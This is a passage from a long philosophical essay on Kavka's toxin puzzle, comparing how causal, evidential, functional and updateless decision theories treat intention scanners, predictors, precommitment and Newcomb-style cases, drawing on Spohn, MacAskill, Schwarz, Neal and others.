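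Another reader thought the ability was trivially possible and sketched a short program to show it. The program first checks its memory for a decision it has already made about the present situation. If it finds one, it acts on it. Otherwise it calculates what to do. The sceptic allowed that an AI might work this way but had been talking about humans. The reply was that humans sometimes fail to keep their resolutions, but they also sometimes fail to follow any decision theory, and nobody concludes from this that the theories make no sense. A third reader had once set out to cover 100 miles, become tired, and stopped to rest until the original determination could overcome the fatigue. The sceptic answered that the real decision to continue was made at that stop.

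The program proves that an agent can consistently act on stored decisions, and a scanner that read its memory at midnight would find "drink". It doesn't prove that acting on them is rational, since a program that checked its memory and then calculated anyway would be 10,000 dollars better off at noon. The program also isn't quite what Spohn describes, because it can't reopen the question, while his agent could but doesn't. The hundred-mile journey is closer to Spohn's case, but the traveller presumably still wanted to finish, whereas someone holding the toxin wants nothing that drinking would bring about.

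Spohn hasn't fully worked out how an agent should choose when to decide. In the 2003 paper, Spohn says an agent should decide at whichever time gives the higher expected utility, but admits that the models can't represent this choice because each one fixes the time in advance. The 2012 paper gives no general rule for an agent who expects her decision situation to change, although the toxin models don't need one, since each contains a single decision and a single act. According to the University of Konstanz, a later project of Spohn's aims to treat the timing of a decision as something the agent decides. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) offers a general rule, under which the agent judges which of her possible future points of view would be better or worse than her present one. In the toxin puzzle, she would have to judge her noon point of view inferior to her midnight one, which is hard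 to justify if she has forgotten nothing and still wants the same things.

### An early cause or a shared function

Spohn and the functional theorists both add whatever produces the act to the diagram, and both evaluate the act together with everything else that depends on what they added. But Spohn adds an event in your life, which has to happen before the reading in order to cause it. FDT adds a mathematical function, which has no position in time and can link two events that share no cause, as Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with their distant calculators.

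The two approaches therefore differ on some predictors. Suppose the payer ignores your brain and consults a program, written years ago by strangers, that happens to reason exactly as you do. The program outputs "drink", so the payer pays you. Nothing you decided tonight caused that output, so Spohn's diagram gives you no reason to drink, unless he can show that you were already committed when the strangers wrote the program and that your commitment influenced them. An agent who follows functional decision theory drinks, because the program computes her decision function.

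Spohn's account and FDT also differ about what happens if the agent reconsiders at noon. A functional agent can work through the whole problem again, as often as she likes, and reach the same answer, because she still treats the midnight forecast as depending on her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage that she can adopt the best disposition on the spot, without a binding precommitment. Spohn's argument requires his agent not to reopen the question, because if she does so at noon, she is in the late-decision diagram and should refuse to drink.

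In exchange, Spohn avoids FDT's need to reason from logically impossible suppositions. His agent only has to work out what would follow if she decided differently tonight, which she can do with ordinary causal reasoning. But the idea of being committed all along brings the two views closer together, because a commitment that follows from how you reason, and that you never made at any particular moment, is hard to distinguish from the output of a decision function.

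## Does the scanner's reading depend on what you will do?

So far, a single number, r, has represented the whole connection between the midnight reading and what you do the next afternoon. But Kavka's scanner detects intentions, so it can read yours correctly at midnight even if you change your mind that afternoon and don't drink.

### Two links between the toxin and the money

It helps to separate the scanner's accuracy from people's constancy. Let s be the probability that the scanner is right about whether you intend to drink. Let a be the probability that you intended to drink, given that you do drink, and b the probability that you intended to drink, given that you refuse. The payer pays you if you had the intention and the scanner detected it, or if you didn't have it and the scanner made a mistake. The chances of payment are therefore:

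- If you drink: sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)
- If you refuse: sb + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (2s − 1)(a − b). With payment unseen, an evidential agent drinks only if that difference, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the cost of the illness:

(2s − 1)(a − b)M > c

This assumes that the scanner's mistakes have nothing to do with what you do later. The earlier figure of 0.99 for r corresponds to a scanner that is right 99 per cent of the time and people who always do what they intended, so that a is 1 and b is 0. Less constant people give different results:

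| | s | a | b | Expected gain in prize money from drinking | EDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking unrelated to intention | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Refuse |
| Drinkers slightly more likely to have intended it | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 98,000 | Drink |
| Drinkers less likely to have intended it | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −98,000 | Refuse |

In the top row the scanner never errs, yet drinking would not be evidence of payment, so an evidential agent refuses to drink and avoids an illness valued at $10,000. In the middle row people are only slightly more likely to stick to their intentions, but drinking is worth $88,000 more than refusing, even after subtracting the illness.

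Frequent changes of mind are not enough to put you in the top row. Suppose half of all recipients intend to drink, but only one in twenty of them does, and one in a thousand of the rest drinks anyway. Almost everyone who drinks will then have intended to, so a is about 0.98, while b is about 0.49. With s at 0.99, drinking adds about 483,000 dollars in expected prize money. Drinking stops being evidence of intention only if people who intended to drink are hardly more likely to do it than people who didn't.

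### The nephew's report

In Kavka's story, your nephew finds either that you are the first recipient or that past winners drank less often than past losers. If you are the first, you have no record, which is different from a record that shows no connection. You have to estimate a and b from other experience, such as how often people carry out plans they made the night before. That experience is a poor guide, because most such plans still look sensible in the morning. But with s at 0.99, drinking is worthwhile if a exceeds b by just over one percentage point. Without a record, an evidential agent would refuse only if she were nearly certain that intentions don't affect what people do with the toxin.

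The other finding is worse for her. If winners drank less often than losers, drinkers won less often than refusers, which is the bottom row of the table. Still, other people's results are evidence about you only if you have no information that sets you apart from them. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this part of the definition of a genuine Newcomb problem. Nothing you know about yourself may alter your probability that the predictor is right, given your choice. Here is an invented record for 200 past recipients in which that condition fails:

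| | Paid, among those who drank | Paid, among those who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive people | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Cautious people | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Everyone | 19 of 60 (32%) | 77 of 140 (55%) |

Impulsive people in this record seldom form a firm intention overnight but often drink on a whim. Overall, about 20 per cent of winners drank, compared with 39 per cent of losers, just as the nephew found. Yet within each group, cautious and impulsive, drinkers were paid ten percentage points more often than refusers. An evidential agent who knows which kind of person she is should therefore drink, because a ten-point higher chance of a million dollars is worth $100,000 in expectation.

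More information can also count against drinking. In terms of the formula, Eells argues that a clear memory of intending to drink puts both a and b close to 1. Such a memory threatens the evidential case for drinking more than the nephew's report does.

### Four ways to build the scanner

A functional agent can use the same formula, but for her, a is the probability that she would have intended to drink if her decision function output "drink", and b is the probability if it output "refuse". A record of past recipients helps her only if it is evidence of how the intention depends on that output. She also needs to know how the scanner works, but Kavka says only that it is the latest device from "the great Doctor X". Neither Kavka nor Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the designs below. The verdicts come from applying the theories to each design, assuming the agent has not seen whether she was paid.

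| What the scanner responds to | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of tomorrow's deliberation | Drink | Drink |
| Your own forecast of what you will do | Drink, unless you clearly remember the forecast | Drink |
| A feeling of resolve | Refuse, if you remember the feeling | Refuse |
| A trait that is more common among drinkers | Drink, unless you know whether you have it | Refuse |

A scanner that simulates tomorrow's deliberation is the easiest case for FDT. If your decision function gave a different output, an accurate simulation would too, so under FDT you should drink.

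CDT may also reach this verdict. Neal argues that only a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts could predict their choices almost perfectly. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were simulated. A causal agent must then allow that she may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the payment. Neal gives the two possibilities equal probability, assumes that the simulated person cares about the real one, and finds that CDT favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem by $499,500. On the same assumptions, CDT favours drinking the toxin by (M − c)/2, or $495,000.

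The usual FDT argument for drinking assumes that the scanner responds to your prediction of what you will do. Philosophers disagree about what an intention requires, but several of their proposals connect it with what you expect of yourself the next afternoon. Kavka requires a reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller requires only that you don't expect to lack a motive that could explain drinking, and Mele requires only that you don't believe you won't even try.

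More specifically, FDT requires that you reach the forecast by thinking through what you would decide. If you expect to drink because you have always kept your resolutions, or because a friend assures you that you will, a different decision tomorrow would not have changed tonight's forecast. But a small amount of foresight is enough. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that you correctly worked out tomorrow's decision, and that otherwise your forecast would have been the same whatever you decided. Then a exceeds b by 0.05, and drinking adds 49,000 dollars in expected prize money, nearly five times what it costs.

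Suppose the scanner responded only to the effort of gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink, as you do at the end of Kavka's story. You could make that effort at midnight whatever you were going to decide the next day. Setting your function's output to "refuse" would not change the reading, so a functional agent refuses. An evidential agent who remembers the effort refuses too, since drinking would give her no further evidence about the reading. Neal cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who makes a similar point about a psychology experiment based on Newcomb's problem. If the participants thought the prediction came from their initial inclinations, which they could feel for themselves, they should take both boxes even under EDT. Kavka would not count a device that detects only this effort as an intention scanner, since he denies that intentions are inner performances.

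FDT and EDT disagree most clearly about a scanner that measures a trait. Neal shows that a predictor could do well using ordinary facts about people, such as their birthplace, their height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To adapt one of Neal's numerical examples to the toxin, suppose that a fifth of people are stubborn, and that 55 per cent of stubborn people drink, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. The payer pays all the stubborn people and a random 14 per cent of the rest. Then 77 per cent of those who drink get the money, compared with only 23 per cent of those who refuse. An evidential agent who doesn't know whether she is stubborn expects 760,000 dollars from drinking and 230,000 from refusing, so she drinks.

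A functional agent treats stubbornness like the smoking lesion. She would be just as stubborn whichever way she decided, so she refuses to drink. The results give her some support, because the payer pays stubborn people whether they drink or not, and those who refuse end up 10,000 dollars better off than those who drink. The same is true on average among everyone else. Drinkers as a group are richer only because more of them are stubborn.

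### Does FDT still win Newcomb's problem?

This verdict about traits makes FDT less appealing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve anything like a model of the chooser's reasoning. The predictor might know only where you are from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Or she might have painted the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing that you would struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such predictions as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes, even though one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be a main reason for adopting the theory.

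Abram Demski, who has also worked on decision theory, suggested in reply that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The stubbornness example gives a reason to revise that intuition, even if MacAskill describes it correctly. When payment depends only on the group you belong to, nobody in either group gains by drinking. But if defenders of FDT accept Demski's suggestion, they can no longer say that its followers do well whenever a predictor is reliable.

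Neal makes the same point but does not settle what FDT recommends when the predictor uses categories. If it recommends taking two boxes, its defenders can no longer argue that it succeeds where CDT fails. It might instead recommend taking one, because the predictor learned about each category by watching earlier participants, who were also using some decision function. If you imagine your function giving a different output, you might also have to imagine those participants choosing differently, which would have changed the predictor's data and so its prediction about you. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and does not pursue it.

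Whether the hypothetical is extravagant depends on which function you vary. Schwarz asks why FDT has an agent suppose that the theory in general recommends an act, rather than just that she is the kind of agent who chooses it. If the function is FDT itself, supposing that it outputs "refuse" changes what every earlier recipient who followed FDT did with the toxin. If enough of the payer's data came from such people, even the reading of a scanner that measures stubbornness could depend on your output. If the function is only your own way of deciding, the supposition doesn't change those earlier choices.

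Schwarz illustrates the danger of the broad reading with his Procreation case. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you value existing even in misery. So FDT recommends having the child, although your choice can't affect whether you were born. One reader, commenting on a defender's reply, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts this result, arguing that a simple expected value calculation favours people who would procreate. Someone who finds the result absurd has a reason to prefer the narrow reading, under which FDT recommends refusing the toxin when the scanner measures a trait.

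Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who drinks. This avoids mathematical impossibilities but makes the stubbornness case harder, because being that kind of agent might involve being stubborn. If so, supposing that you would drink also means supposing that you have the trait the scanner measures, and drinking looks worthwhile after all. FDT therefore needs an account of what to hold fixed when you imagine deciding differently. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply one.

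In the version of Kavka's story where you are the first recipient, the payer has no data from earlier recipients that your function could have influenced. He might still have gathered data in secret, as Neal's predictor does by persuading a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem and recording what they do.

### When do two things compute the same function?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means the same thing on both, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the result. But both calculators do the same thing, and differ only in notation, if the foreign minus sign means the opposite of ours. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right. MacAskill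 therefore argues that whether you should take one box or two may depend on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the predictor's symbols.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because a functional agent doesn't need the two calculators to run the same algorithm. She only needs to know that both displays would have been different if the sum had come out differently, which is true under either interpretation. In the toxin puzzle, she can likewise ignore what the scanner's lights mean and ask whether the lights and the payer's action would have been different if her reasoning had ended in refusal.

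MacAskill thinks the trouble extends to this looser kind of dependence. Most accounts of computation allow physical states to be matched to the steps of a program in a great many ways, so a single process may count as running many programs at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to match your decision function. Imagining a different output from the function would then require imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with your choice. A defender of FDT will want to dismiss such a match as a coincidence, but needs a general account of computation to say why. MacAskill thinks providing one is the best response available. Kavka's case depends less on having such an account, because your midnight forecast is about tomorrow's decision and you make it by considering the same toxin and the same reasons, so no contrived matching of states is needed to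 connect the two.

A related objection is that FDT draws a sharp distinction between cases that don't differ sharply. Suppose something like the smoking lesion causes people to take one box and also causes the money to be there. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that a person looks for the lesion and fills the box when she finds it. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing because an agent is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter. The toxin puzzle suggests that they should not switch. A person acts on the scanner's reading in every version of the puzzle, but if the scanner measures stubbornness, the payer's involvement doesn't make the reading depend on your deliberation.

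MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. You can imagine a series of devices, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, that starts with one that detects a trait and ends with one that simulates your thoughts. Somewhere along the series, a tiny physical change flips FDT's advice. But a flip is not implausible in itself. EDT's advice also flips when r passes 0.505, and the two acts are equally good at that point, so the choice makes little difference. The same could be true of FDT if a − b grew gradually along the series, but FDT has no method for calculating the values in between.

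### Between a category and a copy

Neal's analysis leaves very few cases where only FDT could give the right answer. Neal thinks CDT gives the right answer both when the predictor uses categories and when it simulates your thoughts. Neal says it is hard to know whether there are any cases in between, where a simulation is too accurate to count as using categories but not accurate enough to be conscious.

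The toxin puzzle offers a candidate that Neal does not consider. At midnight, you think through tomorrow afternoon's decision by going over the considerations you expect to weigh then, which is more than sorting yourself into a category. Yet this creates no second person whom you might turn out to be. When you are holding the vial, you know that it is afternoon and that the forecast is over. A causal agent therefore refuses, while a functional agent drinks if the forecast depended, even slightly, on how her deliberation would end.

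The scanner's reading might not depend on what you will do. At midnight, the prospect of a million dollars gives you a motive to conclude that you will drink, and by the afternoon that motive is gone. If wishful thinking would lead you to predict "I will drink" whatever you later decide, then a and b are both 1. The scanner would correctly detect a sincere intention, you would receive the money, and FDT would advise you not to drink the toxin.

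## Is drinking rational once the money is in the bank?

Suppose the midnight reading depends on how you will reason tomorrow, so that people who later drink usually get the million and those who refuse usually don't. Both sides can accept this and agree that tonight you should want to be someone who will drink. They disagree about whether you should drink tomorrow afternoon, when you are holding the vial and can see the million in your account.

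Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem even when you can see that both boxes are full. The arguments are based on precommitment, the value of information and the utility that agents gain. All three also apply to the toxin puzzle when you can see that the money has been paid.

### Acting as if you had bound yourself

The argument from precommitment starts from the premise that causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to drink if someone offered them the means before midnight. It adds that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to predictably behave as though you had, so drinking is rational even for someone who never bound herself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that binding takes foresight and money. An FDT agent drinks without hiring a lawyer to make her do it, while a causal agent would pay one up to 970,000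 dollars.

A causal theorist accepts the first premise and rejects the second. The lawyer's agreement helps cause the payment and makes refusing to drink ruinous. Someone who signed therefore has an ordinary reason to drink in the afternoon that someone who didn't sign lacks. Schwarz describes binding as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. If so, the fact that you should have bound yourself doesn't show what you should do if you still have a decision to make.

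Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the only way to be predictable at midnight, without a lawyer to bind you, is to be someone who really will drink. The causal theorist agrees, but thinks this gives you a reason to want to be such a person, not a reason to drink. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to link the two reasons by arguing that carrying out a rational plan is itself rational, but Levy objects that a plan worth adopting can still end in an irrational act.

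### What the bank statement is worth

The second argument starts from the common idea in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An evidential agent expects seeing her balance to make her worse off, so she would pay not to see it. An FDT agent drinks whether or not she looks, so looking does her no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT treats information as a rational agent should.

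In the toxin puzzle, this argument counts only against EDT. A causal agent refuses whether or not she sees her balance, and expects 10,000 dollars either way. The argument also requires the version of FDT that sets a whole policy at once. Suppose the scanner is strict and requires a willingness to drink even if unpaid, and an FDT agent who sets one output at a time is sure that she would refuse if unpaid. She expects 10,000 dollars if she will see her balance and 980,000 if she won't, so she, like an EDT agent, would pay not to see it.

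The premise about information is also open to doubt. In 1967, I. J. Good offered a proof that an informed decision is always at least as good in expectation as an uninformed one, but Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false". It can fail when other people respond to what you know. For example, a night guard who learns the combination to the safe becomes worth threatening. A defender of FDT could say that robbers would threaten only a guard who would give in, and that a rational guard wouldn't. But this reply assumes FDT's own view of threats, so it can't support FDT.

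### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The third argument is that people who follow FDT get more of what they want, and that the correct theory of rationality should be the one whose followers do best. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether you would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she came to believe the "correct" theory and did worse as a result. They think this argument is what makes the other two persuasive. If people did better by binding or blindfolding themselves, they would be willing to recommend it.

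Critics have long taunted two-boxers in a similar way, asking why they aren't rich if they are so rational. The philosopher David Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because it was already missing when they chose. On this view, both Newcomb's predictor and Kavka's payer reward people for a disposition to choose irrationally. A refuser who finds her account empty can't put the money there by drinking.

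Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward people for following bad theories. For example, a predictor might pay only people who follow the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Those people would get rich, but that wouldn't make the rule rational. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she rewards a predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it. They call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

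Kavka's offer nearly meets this standard of fairness. The payer forbids using hypnotists or hitmen to form the intention, but he forbids them to everyone and doesn't ask which decision theory you follow. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no exact definition of fairness, and in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says this makes the claim that FDT wins every fair problem a weak argument.

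Schwarz points out that even in a fair problem, whether FDT's followers do better depends on which agents you compare. The figures below are for a strict scanner that is right 99 per cent of the time.

| | 100 people who always drink | 100 people who always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number paid | 99 | 1 |
| Final gain if paid | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Final gain if unpaid | −10,000 | 0 |
| Average gain | 980,000 | 10,000 |

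Drinkers do far better on average, but refusers do $10,000 better than drinkers among people who were paid, and also among people who weren't. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the averages, while a causal theorist compares people whose bank balances were the same when they chose.

Averages can't settle whether drinking is rational, because defenders of FDT don't always rely on them. If the scanner detects stubbornness, drinkers are again richer on average, yet FDT recommends refusing because your stubbornness doesn't depend on your decision. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 critique, makes a similar point about the smoking lesion. Followers of EDT would be healthier on average because fewer of them smoke, but defenders of FDT don't count this in EDT's favour. They use averages only when the payment depends on the agent's decision function. That may be the right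 rule, but it is FDT's own, so the argument from utility can't persuade someone who doesn't already accept the rule.

### Should a theory recommend itself?

Another argument from Yudkowsky and Soares relies less on FDT's own assumptions. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't. Under CDT, an agent who can change how she makes decisions should stop using CDT for future problems but keep it for any already under way. A causal agent who got this chance at half past midnight would therefore make herself drink in any future toxin deal, but would still refuse to drink in this one.

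An FDT agent has no such wish to change. Suppose someone offers her a pill at noon that would make her follow CDT until the evening. She turns it down, because if she were going to take it, an accurate midnight forecast would probably have shown that she would refuse to drink.

Some causal theorists accept that CDT recommends its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, cites a distinction from Derek Parfit. A theory is self-defeating if following it frustrates the aims it gives you, and self-effacing if following it requires making yourself believe a different theory. A causal theorist can say that CDT is only self-effacing, and that this doesn't make it false.

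MacAskill compares this to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Someone who consciously applies it to every decision may do less good than someone who simply keeps promises and helps friends. He therefore proposes evaluating acts, people and rules separately by their causal effects. Under this "global" version of CDT, refusing the toxin is the right act in the afternoon, and someone who will drink it is the right sort of person to be at midnight. These verdicts are consistent because the first evaluates an act and the second a sort of person.

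Schwarz suggests that a designer who wanted an agent to do well in such situations could keep the agent's decision theory and change what the agent cares about. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit to blackmail, so people who know her have no reason to threaten her. A causal agent who hated going back on a resolution more than being ill would drink the toxin and get the million. Kavka rules out this kind of pride, so Schwarz's suggestion doesn't help the agent in Kavka's puzzle. But it weakens the argument that only something like FDT could make agents successful in a world full of predictors.

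### Drinking for nothing

The 2026 critique describes a case that closely resembles drinking after payment. While everyone is in a deep sleep, a predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and wakes you only if he predicts that you would. According to the critique, FDT recommends cutting off your leg thirty years later, which is crazy because you are already awake. The toxin does much less harm, which may make drinking it seem less absurd, but the reasoning is the same.

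Drinking is even harder to defend when you haven't been paid, but UDT and the policy version of FDT require it if the scanner is strict. Someone the scanner has misread would know it had made a mistake and still make herself ill for a day.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result in their own blackmail case. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost you $1 million unless you pay her $1,000, but she only threatens people she predicts will pay. She wrongly predicts payment from nine in 10,000 of the people who would refuse. An FDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving the blackmail letter, because refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent refuses even though she knows that the prediction was wrong and that she is about to lose $1 million. Schwarz finds this advice insane because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the letter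 has arrived.

MacAskill's 2019 "Bomb" case has higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She wrote in a note that she had predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

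CDT and EDT both recommend paying the 100 dollars, while FDT recommends taking the bomb. FDT's reason is that if your decision function outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there would be no bomb and you would save 100 dollars. MacAskill argues that taking the bomb violates a principle any decision theory should satisfy: if you know for certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. Drinking the toxin violates the same principle once you have seen your bank balance, whether or not you have been paid.

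Drinking the toxin without being paid is less harmful than the bad outcome in Bomb, because the drinker loses a day instead of her life. But it is much more likely, since it happens to one in every hundred people who always drink.

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski replies that the person facing the bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet with trillion trillion to one odds in their favor, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Someone who would take the left box will almost never find a bomb in it, and Demski thinks we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. He also argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should explain how people come to face it. In the toxin puzzle, that explanation starts with the contract and the scan, before anyone knows the result. Judged from that point, always drinking is worth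 980,000 dollars, even though it sometimes means drinking without getting the money.

MacAskill objects that, by this standard, you should choose an avocado sandwich over a hummus one if you once expected to prefer it, even after tasting both and finding that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that, even by your earlier beliefs, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer.

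The comparison with gambling is less convincing. The unpaid drinker can still put the vial down, and she owes nobody anything, whereas a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make about that bet. The comparison does show that her policy was a good bet, which causal theorists have not disputed.

Wei Dai argues that what you should do in Bomb depends on what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw no bomb and you see one, you can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and you should take the right box even under UDT. If it did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking the left box saves the real person 100 dollars and you lose nothing. Dai concedes that someone who cares only about herself could still reasonably take the right box, and that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. The 2026 critique replies that we can stipulate that the simulation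 isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it. Dai's defence also gives little support to the unpaid drinker if the scanner reads her own midnight forecast, since by the afternoon she knows she isn't a forecast.

Levinstein and Soares presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, but it has won little support among academic philosophers. According to the 2026 critique, Levinstein himself doesn't accept FDT, and probably no academic decision theorist does.

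### When the offer comes again

The unpaid drinker gains nothing by drinking, partly because Kavka's payer makes his offer only once. In Pittard's version, a coin is tossed repeatedly. Each heads brings the toxin, and each tails brings a million dollars to someone who would have drunk it.

Pittard proposes a causal reason to drink after the first heads. He argues that when a rational person decides on reflection to do something, she endorses doing the same in every situation she considers relevantly similar. If this endorsement lasts, it can make her disposed to drink after later tosses too, and that disposition wins her money when the coin lands tails. If the payer reset her brain after each toss, the endorsement would have no later effects and this reason would disappear, though an evidential agent would still drink.

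Under standard causal theory, even this reason fails, because an act's value depends on the difference it makes. If a rational person would drink after later tosses anyway, drinking now changes nothing. Pittard compares drinking now to watering your garden when you know heavy rain will fall tonight. You can cause the garden to get water, but it will get water whatever you do.

Pittard doesn't think this reasoning can be right in general. His reason is a case in which two people both win a million dollars if either presses a button that gives the presser a mild shock. Unlike the rain in the garden, the other person's press is guaranteed only because pressing is rational, so it seems perverse to use that guarantee as a reason not to press. Pittard thinks the same is true of drinking in the repeated toxin case.

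A causal theorist could reply that CDT allows both people in the button case to press almost every time, provided they can choose at random. Suppose each person would pay 100 dollars to avoid the shock, and each presses with probability 0.9999. Pressing and not pressing are then both worth 999,900 dollars, so neither person can do better by changing her plan. This reply makes the button case weaker evidence against CDT, but it doesn't give a causal agent a reason to drink in the repeated toxin case.

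Pittard also finds limits to the argument for drinking. Suppose the toxin is normally green and causes one minute of nausea, but on a single toss it will be red and cause two. If that toss lands heads, the agent has no reason to drink, because refusing the only red toxin doesn't commit her to refusing green ones. The same is true of any toss she knows is the last. An updateless agent would drink the red toxin too, because before the toss an even chance of a million dollars is worth far more than an even chance of two minutes of nausea. Kavka's offer also comes only once, so Pittard's argument supports drinking in the repeated case but not in the original one.

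### Acts, policies or both

Fumagalli describes two camps in the debate over Kavka's puzzle. "Localists" judge a choice by the payoffs still to come, while "globalists" judge it by the payoffs over the whole problem. If the scanner never errs, a localist who has been paid compares $990,000 for drinking with $1,000,000 for refusing. A globalist compares $990,000 for intending to drink and then drinking with nothing for neither intending nor drinking. The globalist leaves out intending to drink and then refusing, because nobody who understands the offer can plan to do that. Fumagalli agrees with the globalists about which payoffs count, but thinks intending to drink is rational only for people with enough control over forming and keeping their intentions.

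The two camps disagree about whether the standard of rationality applies to acts, to policies or to both. They can agree on every payoff and probability, so more facts about the scanner won't settle the dispute. If the standard applies to acts, you should refuse to drink once you know your balance. If it applies to policies, you should drink after being paid, and with a strict scanner you should drink even if you weren't paid.

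In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) argues for judging decisions by the plan that looked best at the beginning. Greene thinks rational ways of choosing are those that, given what you believe, reliably get you what you value. Most decision theorists instead start from principles that seem obvious, such as that only the present situation matters, and consider the practical results later. Greene finds it a serious defect that their theories lead us to expect rational people to do worse than irrational ones. Causal theorists don't regard this as a defect, because they expect it whenever someone rewards a disposition to act irrationally.

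Demski has more recently offered a reason to judge policies that doesn't rely on success alone. An agent's decisions are united largely by the purposes they share, so good advice should not set one decision against another. CDT does this in the toxin puzzle, since at 11 p.m. the causal agent would pay a fortune to stop herself from doing what she will think best the next afternoon. Demski acknowledges that UDT has a drawback of its own, because it needs prior beliefs from which to judge policies and it isn't clear what those should be. He also allows that an agent might care only about what happens in the world she turns out to be in. Such an agent could refuse to drink on finding her account empty without going against any purpose she had at midnight.

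MacAskill applies the standard to both acts and people, so he doesn't have to choose between these positions. The person holding the vial must still either drink or refuse, though. On his view, refusing is the right act, but if she is the sort of person it was best to be at midnight, she will drink.

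## Does the toxin puzzle show anything that Newcomb's problem does not?

The three arguments for drinking after payment were first made about Newcomb's problem, and they apply to the toxin puzzle with little changed except the figures. Kavka's story may therefore add nothing to Newcomb's problem. A LessWrong reader raised a similar doubt in 2009, under Yudkowsky's post listing problems that timeless decision theory could not yet solve. The reader asked whether Parfit's hitchhiker, which opens the post, is "essentially the same as Kavka's toxin". Another reader replied that the two are very similar but differ slightly in focus. The toxin puzzle is about whether you can intend something while also intending to change your mind, and the hitchhiker problem is about another person's prediction.

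This difference is smaller than it sounds. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for studying facial expressions, who can tell from your face whether you mean what you say. He reads your intention, much as the scanner does. You fail his test because you can foresee that you will have no motive to pay once you reach town, and you fail Kavka's for the same reason.

### The case that nothing is new

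Greene compares three stories in which people lose out because others can read their minds. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver can tell what the traveller believes about paying. In a story that David Gauthier adapted from David Hume, two farmers' crops ripen a week apart, and the farmer with the later crop will help with the first harvest only if he can see that his neighbour is disposed to return the favour. In John Broome's story, a shepherd meets a wolf in a narrow pass. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his best lamb. But the wolf can read the shepherd's intentions and sees that he will keep the lamb once the flock is safe.

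Greene argues that beliefs, dispositions and intentions matter in these stories only because they help predict actions. The shepherd might change his mind, so the wolf cares about his present intention only as a sign of what he will do later. Greene supposes that giving up something worth $1,000 goes with a 90 per cent chance of a benefit worth $1 million, and keeping it with a 10 per cent chance. All three stories are then Newcomb's problem with the million-dollar box already open.

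If the scanner is also just a tool for prediction, the toxin puzzle is a fourth version of Newcomb's problem. The theories' verdicts fit this view. When agents can see the money, causal and evidential agents take both boxes and refuse the toxin, while functional and updateless agents take one box and drink. When the money is hidden, only the evidential agent chooses differently, and she takes one box and drinks.

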